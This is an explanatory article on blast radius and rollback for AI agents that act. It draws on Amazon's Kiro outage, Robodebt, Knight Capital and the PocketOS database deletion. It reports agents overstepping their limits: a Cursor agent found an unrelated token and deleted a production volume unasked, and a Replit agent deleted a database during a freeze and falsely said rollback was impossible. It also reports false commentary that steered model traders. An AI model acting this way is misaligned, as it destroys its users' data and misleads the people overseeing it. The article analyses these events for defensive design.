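# Blast radius and rollback when AI systems act instead of only recommending

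## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising?

In computing, the blast radius of a fault is everything that one faulty action, component or credential (a password, key or token that proves authority to a system) can affect before someone stops it. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state, such as by restoring a database from last night's copy. Both ideas are older than current AI systems, but they matter more now that organisations let those systems take actions they once only recommended, such as paying refunds, changing databases, renewing prescriptions or altering live infrastructure.

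A recommendation is an AI output that changes nothing until a person or another system acts on it. An action is an AI output that itself changes the state of a system or the world, such as a payment, a deletion or a message. The same text from the same model can be either, depending on where it is sent. "Refund this order, $60" is a recommendation when it appears on a clerk's screen and an action when it goes straight to the payment system. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a paper on authorising AI actions, describes an acting system's output as an input to another mechanism that holds credentials and can commit transactions or control devices. If a system only produces information, evaluators can often assess just the quality of its content. If it acts, they also have to ask whether this operation, with these details, should run now.

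### A refund agent

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI system to handle refund requests. The system reads a customer's message, decides whether the retailer owes money, pays any refund due, emails the customer and updates the stock record. It handles 2,000 requests a day and pays about half of them, at an average of $60 each. That means it pays out about $60,000 a day and, if it runs around the clock, makes a payment roughly every minute and a half.

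Such a system is an agent, which here means an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research literature and found no agreed definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI stresses that the system works independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and choice of tools. This vagueness has practical effects. In a study that Lassiter and Bent cite, some users hesitated to give an agent any instruction at all because they could not tell how far it would go to carry it out.

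A tool call is a single request from an agent to outside software, for example to read a file or send money. A language model only produces text. The software around it supplies a list of available tools, finds any part of the text that names a tool and the values to use with it, and runs that tool. To pay one refund request, the refund agent might make four calls: look up the order, issue the payment, send the email, and change the stock record. Every call except the lookup changes something outside the agent. The payment system checks the agent's credential and pays if the credential's scope (what it permits) covers the request, whether or not the customer is owed the money.

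*From Intent to Execution Grant* traces how an agent turns a user's request into an internal goal, the goal into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and each call into a concrete operation with specific values. Errors can enter at any step, so the final operation may be unacceptable even if the earlier stages were fine. For example, if a customer returns one shirt from an order of three, the agent may correctly plan a refund for one shirt but then enter the total for the whole order. A clerk could reasonably approve that plan, and the customer would still be refunded the wrong amount.

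The retailer can roll back the stock record because it owns the record and keeps earlier versions. It cannot return the customer's bank account to yesterday's state, but it can correct the payment by charging the customer again for the excess. This is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the exact earlier state. It leaves two extra lines on the customer's bank statement and may prompt a complaint. The email cannot be undone once the customer has read it. It is an external effect, a consequence outside the systems that the organisation can return to an earlier state.

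Some papers use "rollback" more broadly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats compensation as part of rollback, in which software returns the agent to a checkpoint (a saved copy of its state) and runs offsetting actions for whatever has already taken effect. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, uses "external-effect rollback" for undoing a payment or a deletion, and reports that systems capable of it are very rare. The narrower usage is safer for buyers of such systems because a vendor who promises to "roll back" a payment usually means a second payment in the other direction.

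### Degrees of autonomy

There are several stops between advising and acting. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment, which, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts, is the ancestor of the scales that people now apply to self-driving cars and AI agents. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, turned it into the version that most later work cites. Applied to refunds, the ten levels look like this:

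| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the clerk decides and pays |
| 2 | Lists all the options: full refund, partial refund, replacement, refusal |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Pays if the clerk approves the suggestion |
| 6 | Gives the clerk a limited time to veto, then pays |
| 7 | Pays, then tells the clerk |
| 8 | Pays, and tells the clerk only if the clerk asks |
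| 9 | Pays, and tells the clerk only if the system's own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and pays without regard to the clerk |

Up to level 4, the system makes recommendations. A level 5 system acts only if the clerk approves, whereas a level 6 system acts unless the clerk objects. If the clerk has gone to lunch, the level 5 system leaves the customer waiting and the level 6 system pays. From level 7 upwards, the clerk can only react after the system has acted, and from level 8 the clerk may not know that it has acted.

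Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A system can have a different level of automation for each. The retailer could automate message reading and order checking almost completely and still keep payment at level 5, so the refund agent has no single level of autonomy.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) replaced the ten levels with five, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only in situations that someone has marked as risky, and an observer can do little more than watch. They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. A developer can require a very able agent to consult its user before every step, or let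 a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. They also separate autonomy from the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision and do little harm. The retailer therefore has to choose both what the refund agent can access and when it must ask.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and co-authors, 2013) pooled 18 experiments on older kinds of automation. More automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These harms seemed most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. A system that suggests a single refund is already selecting an action, so on this evidence the clerk may become less aware and less able to handle failures while the system is still only advising. None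 of the experiments involved today's language-model agents, so they give reason to suspect the same effect there but don't measure it.

### Two incidents at Amazon

Two disputed episodes at Amazon illustrate the difference between advising and acting. In one, an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice. In the other, according to the Financial Times (FT), the tool itself acted.

The advice case came to light in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week, including one that kept shoppers from checkout, account details and prices for six hours. Amazon reviewed the incidents at a meeting on 10 March. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), a briefing note for the meeting, obtained by the FT, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked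 them to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. The note also listed as a contributing factor the use of generative AI tools for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*. Someone removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Roytburg credits this detail to the FT, while a later Fortune report (2026) credits it to CNBC.

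Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say which incident this was, and the public accounts contain no evidence that the wiki advice was connected to the six-hour outage, which Amazon had attributed to a software deployment.

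Amazon's reply also described the cause as "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. This is hard to reconcile with its own description of the advice. An AI tool turned a stale page into a wrong instruction, which contributed to the incident. Amazon's point about blast radius is more persuasive, since people often follow bad advice and a well-designed system limits the effects.

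The two sides also disagree about what Amazon did next. The FT reported on an email in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, said he planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get sign-off from a more senior engineer for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers using AI tools. CNBC reported that Treadwell had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Both reports describe plans, so Amazon's denial could be true of the rules it adopted.

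The other episode happened in December 2025 and involved Cost Explorer, a service from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that customers use to track their spending. According to GeekWire's summary of a February 2026 FT report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the software runs. Deleting and rebuilding is a common way to fix a broken test system, but if customers are using the system, they lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

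The FT's sources said the tool could do this because AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval before the change, although AWS would normally have required it.

Amazon rejected the FT's framing and attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named bundle of permissions). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the event extremely limited, saying that it affected one service in one of 39 geographic regions and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon told the FT that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action, and that the engineer had "broader permissions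 than expected". It also called the FT's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts differ in tone but largely agree. In both, an engineer had more authority than anyone intended. In its published reply, Amazon does not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment, and it responds to the 13-hour figure only with the word "brief". The remaining dispute is over which step in the chain of events to call the cause. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment by hand, but an engineer who types a delete command has at least read it. Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Even if that is correct, it concerns how often mistakes happen and leaves open how far the effects of each one spread.

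After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A person now again checks a decision before it can lead to a deletion. The Decoder thought the new rule was hard to reconcile with the explanation that user error caused the outage. But peer review is a standard remedy for human mistakes too, so the rule isn't evidence either way about the cause.

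### The delay and the second reader

When an AI system only recommends, a person reads its output before anything happens, and time passes between the output and its effect. Nobody has to design these two protections. When an organisation connects the output directly to the payment system or the server, it loses both unless someone builds them back in.

Companies usually let an AI system act directly to save that time. If a clerk spent two minutes on each of the refund agent's 2,000 daily requests, the reading alone would take about 67 hours, or the full working day of more than eight people. The retailer automates to stop paying for those hours, but a clerk reading the requests might also have noticed that the agent was refunding whole orders instead of single shirts. The business case is unlikely to list that reading as a safety measure.

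The retail incident shows that a second reader can offer limited protection. An engineer had to act on the wiki-based advice before it could affect the live system, and the error still went through. A reader adds protection only by having information that the tool lacks or by checking the tool's sources. An engineer who doesn't know that the wiki page is out of date adds little besides delay, as do people who approve actions without real review.

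Amazon has since described a use of Kiro in which an engineer still reviews the agent's advice and can check it more easily. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) explains how the team that runs Kiro's own servers has the agent investigate alarms with read-only access to AWS accounts, so it has no permission to delete the environment it is diagnosing. After one alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent took 13 minutes and 35 seconds to post a diagnosis and a recommended next step for the engineer on call, who decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. Each claim in a diagnosis links to the query behind it, so the engineer can test the claim without redoing the investigation. When the agent goes wrong because of faulty documentation, it also corrects the document, which is the kind of repair the outdated wiki needed.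 The agent has begun to draft fixes too, which humans must review. The account comes from the product's maker and gives no rate of wrong diagnoses, but it shows that review by a second reader need not take many hours, because the engineer starts with a finished brief.

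## How does scale change the cost of an error?

A clerk who misreads a refund rule gets it wrong for the customers that clerk happens to serve. An agent that misreads the same rule gets it wrong for every customer the rule covers, day and night, until someone stops it. A rough formula for the total is:

cost = actions per day × share that go wrong × loss per wrong action × days until someone finds and stops the error + cost of repair

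Suppose the retailer refuses refunds on clearance items and the refund agent overlooks that exception. If 4% of requests concern clearance items, the agent wrongly pays 80 of its 2,000 daily requests. At $60 each, these refunds total $4,800 a day, or $48,000 to 800 customers after ten days.

Someone then has to repair the error by finding the 800 payments, deciding whether to ask for the money back, writing to the customers and dealing with the replies. At 15 minutes a case, that takes 200 hours, or five working weeks for one person. Charging the customers again would recover some of the $48,000 but add to the hours and the complaints.

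The first four terms multiply, so halving any of them halves the loss. The retailer doesn't know in advance which rule the agent will misread or how many requests the rule covers. It has more control over how long an error runs, and stopping this one after one day instead of ten saves $43,200. A clerk who spends two minutes on each request handles 240 in an eight-hour day. If that clerk makes the same mistake, the retailer loses about $576 a day, and the other clerks may have read the rule correctly. But if all of them learned it from the same faulty manual, the retailer again loses $4,800 a day.

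### Scattered errors and shared errors

An average error rate of 4% can arise in very different ways. Suppose each of the 2,000 daily requests has an independent 4% chance of failing. Errors then average 80 a day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 9. The count falls between 62 and 98 on nearly every day, and the retailer can employ enough people to correct that many errors.

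Now suppose a shared fault, such as a botched update to the agent's instructions, makes the agent mishandle all 2,000 requests on 4% of days and none on the others. The average is still 80 errors a day, but the standard deviation is 2,000 × √(0.04 × 0.96), or about 392. A manager who inspects one day at random has a 96% chance of seeing no errors.

Most real systems fall between these extremes. If n is the number of requests, p the error rate and ρ the correlation between the errors on any two requests, the variance of the daily count (the square of its standard deviation) is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The standard deviation is 9 when ρ is 0 and 392 when ρ is 1, but a correlation of just 0.01 already raises it to 40. Such a weak correlation would be hard to notice by comparing requests two at a time, but 2,000 requests contain about two million pairs, and their small effects add up.

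The clearance mistake is harder to recognise as a shared error because it produces a steady 80 or so wrong payments a day, much as independent errors do. But every clearance request gets the same wrong answer, and every mistake costs the retailer money. Independent errors overpay some customers and underpay others, so they partly cancel in the retailer's accounts, although each affected customer still gets the wrong amount.

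*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the same algebra to a group of AI models acting together. If there are N models, each model's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, which the paper calls a floor. The safety an organisation gains from using several models therefore depends on ρ.

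### Do different models make the same mistakes?

When two language models both get a question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer far more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models using their published answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

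Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. Other things equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and about 7 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since two good models may give the same plausible wrong answer without having much else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how much each question itself leads models to the same mistake. They measured how well replies to 100 open-ended prompts compressed together for each pair of 38 models, assuming that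 replies with more shared structure come from more similar processes. Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten families of test questions, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22. When they chose groups of five models for maximum difference and let each group vote, the groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

This matters to a retailer that wants a second model to check the refund agent's payments. A checker that fails independently on 4% of requests will miss about three of the 80 wrong payments each day, but one that repeats the agent's mistake half the time will miss 40. Kim and colleagues' percentages can't show how often a checker would repeat the agent's mistakes, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. The researchers did find, however, that a model used as a judge gave too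 much credit to less accurate models, since it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models behaved more alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were correlated enough across models that even an unlimited number of such models would cut the variance only by about half. A pair's general capability predicted its correlation, while sharing a provider had no significant effect. The result is based on 21 pairs from seven models, so one unusual model would affect six pairs, but it agrees with the result from Kim and colleagues' much larger sample. None of this research measured the errors of agents working through long tasks with tools, where models might diverge more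 or repeat each other's mistakes at every step.

Models can also make the same error because they read the same source. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models, and the price moved closer to the asset's true value as the models' share grew. They then gave every model the same commentary in every round, which falsely stated that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction every time with neutral commentary, but 42% of the time with the false commentary. The test was severe, since the commentary included an instruction to trade on the false figure, and each condition had only three runs. The retailer's closest equivalent is a policy page that every copy of the refund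 agent reads. If that page is out of date, as Amazon's wiki was, buying a second model that reads the same page won't help.

### Many organisations, one model

The same problem can arise across a whole industry. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that when many firms adopt the same algorithm, they can end up worse off overall, even if it is better than what each firm had before, because they now make the same mistakes together. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of farming a single crop. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), which recounts that result, studies a freight market in which language models act for the shippers. The models agreed extremely closely on the first day. How long this lasted depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacity and ratings responded to what the models did.

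Organisations can share a model and still make some decisions differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of programmers using AI coding assistants, found that the choices programmers made themselves stayed varied, while those they left to the model converged on common defaults. If the same holds for refunds, retailers that share a model but write their own detailed rules will decide differently where those rules are clear, and make the same mistakes in cases they leave to the model's judgement.

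Work in finance has begun to treat this as a separate risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) asks whether many agents together can exceed an institution's tolerance for loss even though each looks acceptable alone. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that each build a portfolio by a different method, and warns that a shared language model could turn them into "a single hidden bet". It recommends mixing models from several families and adding conventional software that doesn't depend on a language model. Because models from different companies make many of the same errors, the conventional software is probably the better protection.

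### Robodebt

Two well-documented cases from before AI agents illustrate the terms of the formula. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It only compared two sets of records and did some division, without a language model, but it turned a recommendation into an action on a national scale.

For years the Department of Human Services had compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, according to the overview of the later Royal Commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after this review.

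Under Robodebt, the mismatch itself could lead to a debt. The department told recipients to go online and explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and treated the result as their income in each fortnight. But Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. The software divides $26,000 by 26 fortnights and records an income of $1,000 for every fortnight on benefits. It then raises a debt, in many cases with a 10% penalty.

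In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week. Its staff had once reviewed that many files in a year. By late January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in this phase, as quoted in AIhub's *the flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients had made contact, so the department had reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases.

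In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

The scheme lasted as long as it did because finding the error didn't stop it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts, and the Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. It continued for almost three more years. When members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt, the department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, as if each error were isolated. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation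 Myrtleford* (2026) that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who cleared the scheme in April 2017.

Besides refunding the money, the government may spend nearly as much on settlements as the scheme collected. It paid about A$112 million under a first court settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists a further A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Together, the two settlements could cost about A$660 million, against the A$751 million collected. The administrators expect to begin the payments that need individual assessment in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Some of the harm cannot be repaired. Beach referred to many documented cases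 of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt claim, and the settlement includes relatives who suffered psychiatric illness as a result.

### Knight Capital

The error at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, ran for about 45 minutes. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

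Knight's software split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. A function called Power Peg had done this job until 2003, when Knight stopped using it but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and they didn't test whether the function still worked without it.

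In July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When trading opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the switch started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests.

The software received 212 small customer orders and made more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each order. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault ran. Counting only the mishandled customer orders would have made the problem look minor, because the trades multiplied within each order. The refund agent could similarly make many payments for one request if it kept retrying a payment that had already gone through, so the retailer needs to count payments as well as requests.

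Knight's loss also shows a limit of the formula, which assumes that every wrong action costs the same. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. A buyer that large pushes up the price it pays, so later mistakes can cost more than earlier ones.

People at Knight could have caught the fault before it did any harm. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers still held Power Peg, so they began to malfunction too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and it kept trading while staff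 looked for the cause. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges under a rule that requires brokers to limit the risks of their access to the market.

### What carries over to AI agents

The clearest lesson for AI agents is the need to stop errors quickly. Robodebt ran for more than four years and Knight's fault for less than an hour, yet each led to wrong transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In both cases there was an early warning, but nobody had both the duty and the authority to halt the system. An AI agent needs such a person as much as older software does. Whenever a customer complains, the agent's owner also needs to ask whether the same mistake has affected other customers. The department in charge of Robodebt had tribunal rulings showing that the mistake affected other people, but chose not to apply them more widely.

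Other features of the two cases apply less well to language models, because both systems followed fixed rules. Once investigators understood the averaging method, they could search the records for everyone it had affected, and Knight's engineers could in principle reproduce the fault exactly. A language model may apply the clearance rule correctly to one customer's message and incorrectly to another that means the same thing. The retailer may then have to review individual requests to find the 800 affected customers.

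A language model could also avoid some of these errors. Robodebt's averaging step could not detect that someone had worked for only half the year. An agent that read the whole file might have noticed and asked for payslips, as the human officers did. A model assigned to read Knight's internal email might have forwarded the 97 messages. But Robodebt continued mainly because officials and ministers defended it after they had cause to know it was wrong. An agent would not have changed that, and a more capable one under the same instructions might have raised the debts faster.

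### The case for one shared system

Central control makes errors easier to correct. When the retailer discovers the clearance mistake, it can correct the agent's instructions once, and the fix applies to every later request. With a team of clerks, it would have to retrain each one, and if each had a different bad habit, it would first have to find them all. The government also corrected Robodebt centrally. In November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, a decision it could have made in 2017, and the following year it promised refunds to everyone who had repaid such a debt.

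*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends shared algorithms on broader grounds, mainly with examples from hiring. Critics worry that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it ranks badly will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so the same number of people go without one however employers choose. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when the results follow from a single ranking. They accept that several different algorithms can pool more information than one equally good algorithm, although a single system that combined them might do as well.

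The argument about jobs depends on a fixed number of places to fill. Refunds and debts have no such limit, so a shared fault adds to the number of people harmed. Robodebt could wrongly claim money from one person without sparing anyone else, and the refund agent can wrongly refuse any number of customers.

Kim and colleagues tested the hiring argument in simulations with real CVs. When 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, and each ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% would have gotten none. But in a market where each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found work got employers they preferred more when all the firms used the same model. The newest models shared more errors than a random selection of models did, but they were accurate enough that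 firms still made the best hires with them.

An accurate agent could benefit the retailer too. If its clerks wrongly pay 4% of requests and the agent only 2% (both figures are invented), the agent saves $2,400 a day in wrong payments, or $876,000 a year, before counting wages. But a rare shared fault could make the agent pay all of the roughly 1,000 daily requests it ought to refuse, at a cost of $60,000 a day. The agent is still much the better choice if this happens one day a year, but a fault that runs unnoticed for 15 days would cost $900,000, more than the whole year's saving.

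## What decides how much damage one wrong action does?

The loss from a single wrong action depends on how much the surrounding systems let one call do and whether anyone can reverse it. The refund agent's typical mistake costs the retailer $60 because its payment tool refunds one order per call. If the tool also accepted lists of orders, one call with the wrong list could pay out $60,000, as much as the agent normally pays in a day, even if the agent were just as reliable.

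### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered. His post indicates that the deletion happened on Friday 24 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date, though some accounts give 25 April.

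The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane regarded as the best model on sale. During a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for the token it needed to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.

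The agent then sent a single volumeDelete request to Railway's API (application programming interface), which lets programs give Railway commands. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the database's backups on the same volume.

The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had a record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from PocketOS's database, but Stripe, its payment processor, kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

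On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had told him the data was back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the restoration took less than an hour once Cooper stepped in. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, even for customers who have not set up backups themselves. PocketOS seems to have permanently lost little or no data. Most of the harm came from the days when nobody could tell Crane that a good copy existed.

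Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over the account. Railway's Abdelwahab writes that the company already offered narrower tokens, limited to a single workspace or project, but that its token-creation page did not make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. The narrower tokens limit where a token works, but Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A token limited to PocketOS's production project and created to manage its domains might still have been able to delete that project's volume.

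Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He called such a backup "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. That made no practical difference to Crane on the Saturday, and he had little reason to count on an offsite copy. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, a support thread from around March 2026, a Railway employee told another customer that the company kept no automatic snapshots or backups of volumes.

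### Four causes

Four conditions combined on 24 April, and changing any one of them would probably have changed the result.

| What happened | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|
| The agent guessed that the volume belonged only to staging | It checks or asks, and deletes nothing |
| The token worked across the whole account and allowed deletion | Railway refuses the request, if the token permits only domain changes |
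| The API deleted the volume at once, although Railway's dashboard waits 48 hours | PocketOS may go offline, but Crane cancels the deletion |
| The backups went with the data | Crane restores a recent backup himself and loses only the latest changes |

The agent's guess explains the mistake, but the only evidence for the guess is an explanation the agent wrote afterwards, which is weak proof of why it acted. The token, the API and the backups determined how much damage the mistake did. Cursor had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules, but these written rules had little effect.

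Both sides had reasons to shift the blame. Crane's post is mostly about the failures of Cursor and Railway, but PocketOS had left a powerful token in an ordinary file and evidently had no recent copy of its database anywhere else. In its headline, Railway blames "your AI" for using a function that Railway had built without an undo. But they largely agree on the remedy. Crane wanted the API and the token system to enforce limits, because a model can ignore written instructions. Abdelwahab also concludes that destructive actions should be reversible and tokens should be scoped to the task.

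Within days, Railway changed its API to use soft deletes, which take effect only after 48 hours and can be cancelled by the customer before then. It also began to delay the deletion of backups. It promised to make clearer what each token can do, and encouraged customers to connect agents through its own tools, which use short-lived tokens or hold destructive changes for a person to review. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

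The change may not have covered every kind of deletion. *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026) describes how a customer accidentally deleted a live project from the command line on 18 June. Railway replied that deletions through the command line and the API took effect immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. This contradicts the April announcement. The person replying may have used old guidance, or the new delay may have applied to volumes but not to whole projects. The thread closed without a public answer on whether Railway found the data. Testing a provider's undo on something unimportant would show whether it works before anyone has to rely on it.

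*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes two earlier incidents that followed a similar course. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a declared freeze on changes, then told him that a rollback was impossible, although Replit's rollback worked. In February 2026 an agent moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club deleted the organisation's database and its automated snapshots, and AWS restored the data a day later from a snapshot that its support team held internally. In all three cases the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data survived somewhere the agent could not reach.

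### Mistakes inside a working database

Railway's offsite copies protect against the loss of a volume, but an agent can also destroy data while the volume stays intact. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked Railway for the same recovery after running a command that erased a whole group of tables. The customer was told that the two cases were very different, because the volume still existed and the database had carried out a valid command.

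Kaya and colleagues tested whether the damage from mistakes of this kind depends mainly on the AI model, the limits placed in front of the database, or the database engine (the program that stores the data and executes commands). They published their hypotheses before the main runs.

The researchers first used a script, not an AI, to make 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping (deleting) a table or deleting rows without a filter, on four database engines: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. They marked every fiftieth record in an invented shop's production data. They counted a permanent loss if a marked record wrongly vanished or changed and the engine's own recovery features could not restore it.

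Without preparation, most of the mistakes caused permanent loss on every engine: 17 of 21 on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on both MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. Only one mistake, dropping a table inside a transaction (a group of commands that can still be cancelled together), had different results on different engines. PostgreSQL and SQLite could bring the table back, but MySQL and MariaDB could not.

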